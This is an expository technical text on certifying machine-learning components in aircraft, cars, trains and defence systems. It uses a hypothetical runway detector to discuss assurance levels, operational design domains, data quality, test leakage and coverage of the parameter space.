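# Certifying machine-learning models in aircraft, road vehicles, trains and defence systems

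## What certification asks for and why learned models do not fit

Certification is the acceptance, based on documented evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. For airliners, this acceptance comes from a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the evidence, and the authority relies on the assessor's opinion. Carmakers must ensure that each new model meets national and international norms, but they follow ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of a car's electronics, voluntarily. Safety engineers often call all these arrangements certification, even when a manufacturer vouches for its own product.

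Nobody can show that a product carries no risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as the frequency of a harm combined with its severity, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Manufacturers want these models in vehicles for tasks that nobody can write good rules for, especially recognising things in camera images. Certification was developed for software with written rules, and much of the evidence it requires depends on them.

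### From hazard to test

In a hypothetical runway detector, a camera in an airliner's nose films the approach. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, finds the runway in each image and outputs the pixel positions of its four corners. Ordinary software converts the corners into the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point, and the autopilot steers by that position.

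A company seeking approval begins with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the function can fail and ranks each by its worst effect. If the detector finds no runway and reports this, the pilots climb away and try again. If it reports a runway forty metres to the left of the real one and nobody notices, the aircraft can touch down on grass, and analysts would probably class that failure as catastrophic. In aviation, according to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), safety engineers use the ranking to set a maximum probability per flight hour for each failure and an assurance level for the component behind it. The assurance level is the rigour that the component's developers must apply.

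The developers write requirements for the system and refine them into high-level and then low-level requirements for the software. They write code to meet the low-level requirements and test it. They also document links in both directions between each requirement and the design and tests that satisfy it. This traceability lets a reviewer find the purpose of any piece of code. Finally, the developers give the authority an argument that runs from the hazards down to the test records.

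| Worst effect of the failure | Aviation level | Aviation target per flight hour | Nearest road level | Nearest rail level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | DAL A | 10⁻⁹ | ASIL D | SIL 4 |
| Hazardous | DAL B | 10⁻⁷ | ASIL C | SIL 3 |
| Major | DAL C | 10⁻⁵ | ASIL B | SIL 2 |

A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour allows one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight. DAL stands for development assurance level, ASIL for automotive safety integrity level and SIL for safety integrity level.

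The rows match by rank only, and many engineers would put ASIL D nearer to SIL 3. Aviation engineers derive the level from severity and may adjust it if the rest of the system offers protection. Road engineers also consider how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could still control the car. Railway engineers start from the hazard rate they can tolerate. Each level also requires different activities, so a supplier cannot expect an aviation authority to give DAL A credit for ASIL D evidence.

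The failure rates in the table apply to the failure as a whole, not to any piece of software. Engineers can estimate how often random hardware failures will occur from the known failure rates of the parts. A mistake in conventional software gives the same wrong result whenever the same input occurs, until someone corrects the design. Developers therefore show that they worked with the rigour required by the assigned level instead of calculating a failure rate for the code, on the reasoning that stricter work leaves fewer mistakes.

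A learned model does not fit this division. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic ones in software, whereas learned software has both. They conclude that the current software standards do not apply to it. The word "random" is debatable, since a finished network gives the same output every time it receives the same image, but its developers have no list of the images on which it errs and can only state what proportion it gets wrong.

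### When the behaviour comes from data

The detector's makers use supervised offline learning. They collect images x₁ to xₙ and label each with its true corner positions, uᵢ. The network is a function h_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, or weights, of which there may be millions. Training searches for the θ that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ), where L measures how far an answer is from its label. "Offline" means that the makers finish training and freeze the weights before the detector enters service. Delseny and colleagues consider only this kind of learning, as a reasonable first step towards certification, and exclude systems that keep learning in operation.

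Three kinds of error can remain even when everyone does their work properly. First, there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the true relation between images and corners. Second, the training images are only a sample, so the weights that fit them best may not fit the world best. Third, the search may stop at a setting that is good but not the best. These errors are not bugs, so reading the code line by line will not reveal them.

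The first problem is that learned models break the chain of requirements. "Find the runway" is a usable high-level requirement, but nobody can refine it into low-level statements about pixels; if anyone could, there would be no need for learning. The National Academies committee observes that training examples take the place of the written specification. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Luettig and colleagues suggest that developers trace high-level requirements to requirements on the data, and treat the data as the low-level layer. This gives an auditor something to follow, but it leaves a gap between the requirements and the model's behaviour, because no one can say which weight serves which requirement.

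The mismatch with learned models is more visible in testing. Aviation testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that their tests have exercised. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, and at level A, testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Coverage is informative for hand-written code because its branches determine what the program does. If no test triggers a landing routine's rule "if the height is below 50 feet and the wheels are down, reduce thrust", then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the rule should not be there.

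The code that runs a neural network is mostly matrix arithmetic. In a simple layer, it multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. A programmer can write this as two nested loops and one comparison, and the next layer reuses the same lines with different numbers. One photograph that produces some positive and some negative values will run every statement and send every decision both ways. Each decision contains a single condition, so the photograph meets even the level A criterion. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the detector would no longer find runways, but the same photograph might well still give 100 percent coverage.

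Delseny and colleagues also conclude that most inputs execute the same code, so covering that code is weak evidence that the behaviour is correct. Conventional tests can still catch errors in the arithmetic, such as an overflow or a wrongly coded function. Some researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a test activates instead of the lines that it runs. According to Luettig and colleagues, studies have shown that this does not cover the behaviour as line coverage does for ordinary code, and how much testing is enough remains an open question.

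### Seven challenges

In spring 2021, committees of two aviation standards bodies published companion documents, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). Both compare existing standards with the way engineers develop learned systems and report a mismatch. EUROCAE describes its document as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". The committees went on to draft a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

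In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 research papers from 2015 to 2020, with transport in mind. They found no method for certifying learned software, if certification means that a third party gives written assurance of conformity. They sorted the work under six headings: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and direct proposals for certification. Researchers mostly studied these subjects separately, which is a weakness for certification because a safety argument has to combine them for the same product.

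DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, made the most systematic attempt of that period to say what is missing. Delseny and colleagues wrote for its certification workgroup, which included engineers from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental, the French railway operator SNCF and the French defence procurement agency, among others. The workgroup settled on eight properties that a learned system should have to be certifiable: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Its members considered all eight necessary, but not sufficient.

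They then looked for the places where the properties are hard to achieve, and did so in three ways.

They first went through a typical development process and asked what a bad choice at each step would do. They planned to trace each fault through to the safety of the whole system, but this proved intractable because training is too opaque. They settled for assessing how each choice affects the eight properties.

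Authorities already accept some products that share an awkward trait with learned models. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, also depend on empirical data. Engineers validate them under a standard for that one function, using prescribed tests based on precise statistical knowledge of satellite and atmospheric errors. Commercial processors are partly black boxes too, but they have a fixed instruction set and long service in great numbers of devices, both of which a learned runway detector would lack.

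Luettig and colleagues give a precedent closer to the example. Existing rules for automatic landing already include probabilities. The chance of touching down within 60 metres of the threshold, the start of the runway, must be about one in a million. Applicants fly a test programme across a range of weights, winds and ground stations, and one accepted method needs as few as 46 successful approaches. Certification therefore already allows statistical evidence, but 46 successes cannot by themselves establish a rate of one in a million. They are presumably accepted because only a few things disturb a landing on a radio beam, and the physics of those is well understood. Nobody has a comparably short list of the things that disturb the recognition of a runway in an image.

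The third analysis started with models that have convenient properties and worked back to the tasks they could perform. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests, so a person can read it from top to bottom, but trees handle images poorly. Mathematicians can prove certain statements about small neural networks, and have done so for one that gives drones collision-avoidance advice, but the proofs do not yet extend to networks large enough to process camera images.

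The result was a list of seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Six come from the list of properties. Probabilistic assessment, the one addition, is the problem of relating a model's error rate to a safety target such as 10⁻⁹. The list reflects the judgement of experienced engineers, most of them from companies with products to certify, and nobody has tested whether it is complete. It leaves out cybersecurity and largely leaves out maintenance after entry into service.

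The workgroup's rule of thumb for probabilistic assessment is to compare the model's error rate with the risk the system is allowed to carry. If the error rate is far higher, rigour in writing the code hardly matters, and the system needs an independent means of filtering out the model's errors. If the two are of the same order, the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes must together stay within the allowed risk. The existing standards suffice only if the error rate is far lower. A runway detector whose failure could be catastrophic would almost certainly fall under the first case.

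### Average cases and rare ones

The National Academies committee takes an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. Relying on a 2019 paper, it puts the best accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, at 97.0 percent, which is an error rate of 3.0 percent. The committee finds that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

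The comparison is only rough, because the first number is errors per photograph and aviation's 10⁻⁹ is failures per hour. At ten images a second, a 3 percent error rate would mean about 1,080 wrong images an hour, but a single wrong image need not harm anyone if the software compares it with neighbouring images. However, errors tend to occur in consecutive images, because the glare that spoils one image also spoils the next. The size of the gap for a real system therefore depends on its design, but it seems safe to say that the gap is large.

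The committee traces the cause to training, which minimises average error. Suppose that one approach in a thousand meets low sun on a wet runway, and that the detector fails on all of these. Its average error rises by 0.1 percentage points. If the same weights remove 0.2 points of error on ordinary days, the average still improves, and training will select them. A safety engineer would reject the trade, because the hazard analysis concerns the approach with the low sun. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich contrasts the machine-learning community's interest in average accuracy with the safety engineer's worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

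As a remedy, the National Academies committee favours dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each according to the potential harm, and gathering data until the model meets it. A separate team would collect its own data for verification. Separate targets would prevent a good average from hiding poor performance in one scenario, but only if somebody has identified that scenario. For unforeseen inputs, the committee concedes that developers must rely on assumptions they cannot check before the product is in use.

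### The argument and its premises

Suppose the runway detector has passed its tests. On a large set of images not used in training, it placed the corners within tolerance in all but a small, known fraction of cases. Its makers want to conclude that it will be safe enough on real approaches. That conclusion requires seven premises in addition to the test result.

1. **The operational design domain is stated fully.** This domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the detector is designed to work: which runways, what weather, what light. The premise fails if the authors forgot, say, snow that hides the runway's edges.
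2. **The data cover it.** The images include every part of the domain, down to the wet runway under a low sun.
3. **Test results carry over to operation.** The error rate on the test images is a fair guide to the error rate in flight.
4. **Small changes do no harm.** A smear on the lens or a slight shift in colour does not move the reported corners by forty metres.
5. **Foreign inputs are caught.** If the camera delivers something unlike anything in the training data, the system notices before the autopilot acts on the answer.
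6. **The world stays as it was.** Airports do not change their markings or lighting so much that the images of five years ago mislead.
7. **People can understand enough to judge.** The engineers, the authority and the pilots know enough about how the detector reaches its output to tell whether the other six premises hold.

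## The operational design domain

The argument for the runway detector starts from the premise that its makers have fully stated its operational design domain. The term comes from the car industry, where it means the conditions in which an automated vehicle should be able to drive, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. Aviation regulators borrowed it and gave it a narrower meaning.

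The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines two domains in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The operational domain (OD) describes the operating conditions for which engineers design the whole system, and the ODD describes those for the learned component alone. The ODD lists operating parameters and gives each one a range and a distribution (how often each value should occur). It also records dependencies, such as when the permitted range of one parameter changes with the value of another. EASA introduced the component's ODD because descriptions of a whole system lack the detail engineers need to select training data. A car's ODD therefore corresponds to an aircraft's OD.

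The OD, the ODD, the training data and actual service can all differ. Suppose an airliner may land by day or night, so both are in the OD, but its makers designed the detector for daylight only, and the crews who collected the training images flew mostly around midday. A landing half an hour before sunset is then inside the ODD but rare in the training data. If air traffic control delays the flight by an hour, the landing is outside the ODD but still inside the OD. The makers don't control when the aircraft lands, because that depends on airlines, weather and traffic. Service can also bring conditions that nobody specified in either domain.

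*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the distinction an architectural requirement. The component should receive only inputs that lie in its ODD and also match the distribution considered in training. These conditions are separate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the training distribution can, in theory, extend beyond the ODD as well as fall short of it. They draw it inside the ODD only because developers normally collect data to represent an ODD they have already written.

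### Scenarios for cars, data points for aircraft

Road engineers describe a vehicle's ODD by its surroundings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the road standard ISO 34503, which has three headings: scenery, meaning whatever stays in place; environment, such as weather; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. Engineers enter each condition in a table, mark it as included or excluded, and derive test scenarios from the table. For instance, "driving at night in the rain" becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and a rainfall above zero, and a tester then picks starting values for a particular run.

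In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start instead from the data that a component receives. They wrote the paper as a foundation for the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. They doubt that aviation can simply adopt road guidance, because aviation regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance. Their method sorts every possible data point by its position relative to the ODD.

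One example of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, which is true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. A learned component handles the takeoff part of the envelope, and its ODD is 0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft. The designers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above because there are too few data on takeoffs below sea level to train it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the component is used in one of them, it operates at speeds up to Mach 0.5, and the designers discover in service that they missed a requirement.

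| Category | Position relative to the model's ODD | Example (Mach, altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, away from the boundary | 0.225, 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | 0.1, 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner that flights can reach | 0.4, 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | At a combination of limits that no flight reaches | 0, 15,000 ft (no airport has a runway that high) |
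| Outlier | Outside | 0.4, −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 0.35, 2,000 ft, recorded in place of 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | 0.3, 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air |

The same point can fall into different categories in different domains. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains the model, so the component must accept that input and send it to something other than the model.

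EASA defines some of the same terms differently. It uses "edge case" when the value of one parameter is rare, and "corner case" when the values of two or more are rare. A takeoff at sea level is an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues because zero is the model's lower altitude limit, but it isn't one under EASA's definition because such takeoffs are common. A supplier who promises to test "all edge cases" should therefore state which definition applies.

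Novelties are the most troublesome category. The model receives only a Mach number and an altitude. If all its training data came from cool air, a takeoff in hot air can produce a familiar pair of numbers that requires a different response. In the example, the model responds to Mach 0.3 as though it were 0.225. Those figures are only notional, since at a fixed airspeed the air would have to be nearly 80 percent hotter on the absolute scale to lower the Mach number that far. But the mechanism is sound, and Kaakai and colleagues conclude from it that monitoring in flight may never reveal a novelty, because if engineers had a signal that revealed it, they would have made that signal a parameter of the ODD. Sometimes the problem is detectable because the output falls outside its plausible range. Otherwise, protection depends on engineers finding the right parameters during development.

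### An ODD for the runway detector

A first ODD for the runway detector might look like this, with invented values.

| Parameter | Included | Expected distribution | Source during flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 300 m to 5 km | Even along each approach | Satellite position, airport database |
| Glide angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | Mostly close to 3° | Satellite position, airport database |
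| Time of day | Sunrise to sunset | As in the airline's timetable | Clock and position |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | Mostly above 10 km | Airport weather report |
| Runway type | Paved, with painted edges and threshold | As at the airports on the network | Airport database |
| Camera state | Clean lens, in focus, normal exposure | Nearly constant | Camera self-test |

The list for a real system is also short. EASA's concept paper uses the example of Daedalean's visual landing aid, which shows guidance to the pilots of small aircraft in daylight. The main operating parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and the component's ODD adds at least brightness and contrast. The network's input is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers.

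Let p stand for the listed parameters and u for everything else that affects the picture. The camera produces an image x = g(p, u), where g stands for the optics and the scene. The ODD limits p but not u, so a single choice of p corresponds to a huge number of images. In the takeoff example, the parameters were the model's input, and the only thing missing was an unlisted cause such as air temperature. For a camera, the unlisted causes include everything that can appear in front of the lens.

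Consider three approaches that satisfy every row of the table:

- The rain stopped ten minutes ago and visibility is excellent, but water on the runway reflects a bright sky and the white edge lines disappear into it.
- The airport has moved the runway's edge lines and painted over the old ones, which still show through a few metres away.
- Afternoon sun glances off a hangar roof and lays a bright streak alongside the runway, where an edge line might be.

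Werner and colleagues adapt a tabular format from the road standard. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers must check that assumption. The assumption could easily be false in these three cases, and developers can check only the omissions they think of.

The makers can add rows. One that excludes wet runways would deal with the reflection, but it would also switch the detector off for much of a northern European winter. They would prefer to exclude water only when the sun is low and ahead of the aircraft. The streak from the hangar is harder to exclude because it does harm only if this particular network wrongly detects it as an edge. That depends on the trained weights, so nobody could have written the condition down before training.

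One response is to describe the image as well as the flight. Dario and colleagues cite work by Cappi and others, who use the aircraft's position to work out the runway's expected shape in the image, then name the features by which people recognise a runway. This brings the ODD closer to the component's input, but it still depends on someone naming the right features.

### Writing the list, or deriving it

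Two overlapping groups at the German Aerospace Center each published a proposal in 2026 for making ODDs more complete. One proposal improves how experts write the list, and the other derives the boundary from records.

Werner and colleagues give the experts a procedure. The developers describe how people will use the system and write its OD as a table of included and excluded conditions. They break the system into functions and identify those that a learned component will perform. They decide which OD conditions matter to the component and convert those into the form in which it receives them. Then they add the properties of the sensors, search existing standards and data sets for conditions they overlooked, and ask independent experts to review the result. The resulting table for the component has two more columns than the system's, one for each attribute's distribution and one for the sensor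 that supplies it.

They tried the procedure on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft and uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice. They replaced absolute altitude, for example, with altitude relative to the other aircraft, because a vertical manoeuvre depends on relative altitude. By their count, the ODD for horizontal advice has 16 attributes, compared with six in the MLEAP research consortium's earlier ODD for the same use case. One of the added attributes limits the other aircraft to aeroplanes, whereas the earlier ODD would have allowed helicopters in the data.

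More rows do not guarantee a more accurate ODD, however. The new ODD sets both the pilot's reaction time and the satellite positioning error at zero. Werner and colleagues take the reaction time from earlier research, but taken literally it excludes every flight with a human pilot. Most of the distribution column is empty because nobody had yet collected the data for it. The format also cannot express a condition that combines several parameters, such as low sun on a wet runway, or one that depends on the order of events. Under EASA's definition, an ODD should include dependencies between parameters, so this is a shortcoming, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge.

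Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, begin with recorded operating conditions x₁ to x_N. Around each record they place a smooth bump, αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score α(x) reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using records held back for this purpose, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future records from the same source. If they already know of conditions outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps in α until those conditions score low.

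The method did well on artificial domains with awkward shapes, including a ring and a banana. Christensen and colleagues also applied it to vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. They knew the true domain in both cases, so they could check the results. More than 99 percent of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10 percent of future records, it accepted only 59 percent of the conditions inside the vertical domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

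This caution is useful, but the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues note that an unsafe condition in the records stays inside the ODD, and they offer the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert work. The method can also set limits only on recorded parameters. If nobody recorded air temperature or water on the runway, more data on other parameters will not add them to the ODD. Drawing the ODD around the training data would also make the next premise, that the data cover the ODD, true almost by definition, so an authority could learn little from it. Werner and colleagues could not tell from EASA's guidance whether the agency would accept an ODD derived from data, and assumed that the ODD must come from the requirements.

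### Whether safe edges are enough

Dario and colleagues raise the central objection that, in most cases, engineers turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the operational domain well. This can be overstated, since listing the conditions that affect a task, such as glare, is easier than writing rules for performing the task in those conditions. But the objection does show that nobody can prove such a list complete.

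A defender of the ODD can reply that it need not describe everything inside it, as long as instruments can check its boundary and the system behaves safely there, for instance by returning control to the pilots in good time. The score of Christensen and colleagues would suit this purpose because it falls gradually and could trigger a warning before the aircraft reaches the boundary. The reply is convincing for daylight and visibility, which change slowly and which the crew can establish without the detector. But it holds only if whatever makes the component fail also pushes a listed parameter past its limit.

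A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of that assumption. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The Board concluded that the crash was probably caused by the car's operator failing to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

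The car was on a road that Uber used for testing, in dry weather and at an ordinary speed. A monitor that checked road, weather and speed would not have detected a problem, because the gap was in handling pedestrians outside crossings, who could appear even when all three were within the domain's limits. Uber could have excluded such pedestrians from the domain on paper, but Herzberg would still have crossed the road. A manufacturer cannot control what other people do on the roads it chooses for its cars.

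The crash is weaker evidence for the claim that nobody can specify the input. People often cross roads away from marked crossings, and any engineer could have put that on the list. The system also didn't need a complete list to avoid the collision. At about 44 miles an hour, the car would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road takes about 30. A rule to slow down for any object ahead whose path the system could not predict would probably have saved the pedestrian.

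Only a weaker version of the first premise holds for the runway detector: the makers have listed the conditions they could foresee, and the aircraft can check whether those conditions are met. The wet reflection and the streak from the hangar roof remain inside the ODD, so the detector has to handle them or detect when it cannot.

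## Data quality and representativeness

A runway detector can learn to handle a wet, reflecting runway only from its training images. In conventional software, a programmer can write a rule to ignore old, painted-over edge lines, and a reviewer can read that rule. For the detector, developers must instead collect images in which the old lines show through and label the corners of the new lines. If the labellers follow the old lines by mistake, the data will contain a wrong requirement that no document states.

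*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA therefore wants applicants to write down quality requirements for all their training, validation and test data. Validation data are the examples developers use to choose between versions of a model. Five properties of the data matter most.

| Property | Demand | How the runway data could fail |
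|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | The recorded answer is the true one | A labeller marks an old edge line |
| Completeness | The data cover every part of the ODD | No image shows a wet runway under a low sun |
| Representativeness | The data have the same distribution as the inputs met in operation | Most images come from midday, most landings from the evening |
| Independence | Test data share no source with training data | Images from one approach are in both sets |
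| Traceability | Developers can follow each item back to its origin and through every processing step | Nobody knows which camera took a batch of images |

Traceability matters most when something goes wrong later. If the makers learn in the third year that one camera had a faulty lens, they need to find every image it took and every model they trained on those images.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the makers want to confirm that the detector errs on only 0.01 percent of images. They have a million test images, and 1 percent of the labels are wrong. A perfect detector would disagree with all 10,000 wrong labels, so its measured error rate would be 1 percent. A detector that exactly met the target, with 100 errors, would disagree with about 10,100 labels, so its measured error rate would be 1.01 percent.

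The makers could subtract the label errors if they knew how many there were. If they re-checked 10,000 randomly chosen images to find out, they would expect about 100 wrong labels, but chance would typically move that count by 10 in either direction. The share of wrong labels would then be uncertain by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the error rate they are trying to confirm.

It is better to re-check only the images on which the detector and the label disagree, which means looking at 10,100 images instead of a million. But the checkers must be much more careful than the labellers. If they also go wrong 1 percent of the time, they will make about 100 mistakes, as many as the detector. They will never see the images on which the detector and the label agree but are both wrong. Such errors are likely if the same people labelled the training images, because the detector will have learned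 their habit of following the old lines.

Delseny and colleagues suggest measuring the same attribute in different ways. This is practical for a runway because the aircraft's satellite position and a surveyed map of the airport determine where the runway's corners must appear in the image, without a human labeller. This method has its own systematic errors. For example, an error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's recorded mounting angle would shift every label by about five metres at a distance of three kilometres, and comparing images with each other would not reveal it.

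### Leakage between training and test

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences training. An airliner takes a little over a minute to approach a runway from 5 km to 300 m away, so a camera that takes ten images a second records about 670, each almost identical to the next. If the developers shuffle all their images and set aside a fifth for testing, about 96 percent of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network that had memorised the training images would do well on the test but badly on a new flight.

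Splitting the data by flight keeps neighbouring images together, but the same runways can still appear in both the training and test sets. This is a fair test if the aircraft will land only at airports in the training data. Otherwise, the developers should hold back whole airports for testing. Developers can also cause leakage by repeatedly testing and adjusting the model until the result is good, because their adjustments then fit that particular test set. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), which summarises a European research project on approving machine-learning components in aviation, lists an unsuitable split as a common mistake.

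### Complete or representative

Completeness and representativeness conflict. Suppose again that one approach in a thousand involves low sun on a wet runway. A representative set of 10,000 approaches contains about ten of these. If the detector handles all ten, its makers still cannot tell whether it fails on one such approach in twenty or one in a thousand.

So the makers collect more approaches with low sun on a wet runway, and build a test set of 1,000 of these and 9,000 ordinary approaches. The detector fails on 50 of the low-sun approaches and 9 of the ordinary ones. This gives the makers a usable estimate of the failure rate in the dangerous condition, 5 percent. The overall failure rate of 0.59 percent is a poor estimate of the rate in service, because dangerous approaches are a hundred times as common in the test set as in real flights.

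Reweighting corrects the overall figure. Each result counts in proportion to how common its condition is in service:

0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 5% ≈ 0.105%

The correction is accurate only if the weights are. If low sun on a wet runway occurs on one approach in 200, its contribution is five times larger. The 1,000 added approaches must also be typical of their kind, and they won't be if the crews flew all of them at one airport in one week of October. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the data.

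Developers can also reweight during training, for instance by multiplying the loss on the ten rare approaches by 100. This gives those approaches more influence on training, but it adds no new information about wet runways, and the network may memorise the ten examples. Galibert and colleagues consider the trade-off unavoidable, since developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them. They tested two remedies for unbalanced data on a collision-avoidance network and found no clear improvement on unseen inputs, though they thought the remedies might help its stability and robustness.

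One proposed solution is to require only the test set to be representative, which would leave developers free to enrich the training set. Some members of Delseny and colleagues' group supported this, but it remained very controversial within the group. Opponents feared that developers would discover weak training data late and that certification would lose a layer of verification. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem for the test set, because developers still need one representative sample to measure the overall rate and a separate, enriched sample for each known hazard.

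### Counting the combinations

Engineers can check completeness by dividing each parameter of the ODD into ranges, or bins, and counting which combinations appear in the data, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Ten thousand landing approaches, each with one value per parameter, could fill at most about 0.1 percent of them.

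Pairwise coverage is a much weaker requirement, under which every value of each parameter must only occur together with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover. A single approach covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen approaches would be enough.

Covering only pairs of conditions requires fewer approaches because it ignores anything that takes three conditions to produce. The reflection on the runway, for example, needs a wet surface, a low sun and a runway that points towards the sun. The data could include a wet runway with a low sun behind the aircraft, a dry runway with a low sun ahead, and a wet runway that points towards a high sun. These cases contain every pair of the three conditions, but the reflection never appears. Ten parameters with five bins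 each have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 40 approaches can cover at most 4,800 of them.

Engineers disagree about whether EASA expects test data to cover every combination of ODD parameter values or only every pair, and the answer could decide whether a project is feasible. The agency's concept paper calls for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", without saying what level is necessary. In an April 2026 paper, Stefani's group at the German Aerospace Center required coverage of every combination. By August, Stefani and colleagues were describing pairwise coverage as the level anticipated in one of EASA's objectives.

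### An attempt at full coverage

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that makes full coverage manageable by removing combinations of parameters that do not matter. Engineers first merge related parameters where they can, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out which parameters depend on each other and use those dependencies to exclude impossible or harmless combinations. They divide what remains into bins, with finer bins where safety is more sensitive. Finally, they compare the bins with the recorded scenarios and list the empty bins as the next scenarios to run.

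The method was applied to VerticalCAS, a neural-network collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues achieved most of the reduction by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and putting all previous advice into one bin, which left 192,000 combinations. They then excluded encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically or could not come close enough in time. For example, with ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, a pilot can close a gap of about 530 feet, so an aircraft 1,200 feet above poses no threat. These two exclusions removed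 60 percent of the combinations and left 76,416.

The 1.97 million records from earlier simulations covered 3.36 percent of the 192,000 combinations and 2.62 percent of the 76,416. Stefani and colleagues expected low figures because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. They value the result for its list of gaps.

The claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination is harder to accept. The network takes the previous advice as an input, so it may respond wrongly after one kind of advice and correctly after another, and grouping all previous advice into a single bin hides the difference. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed leaves out every encounter in which that aircraft climbs or descends. Even two aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the network does not tell the pilot to reverse. A test of the network should probably include such encounters.

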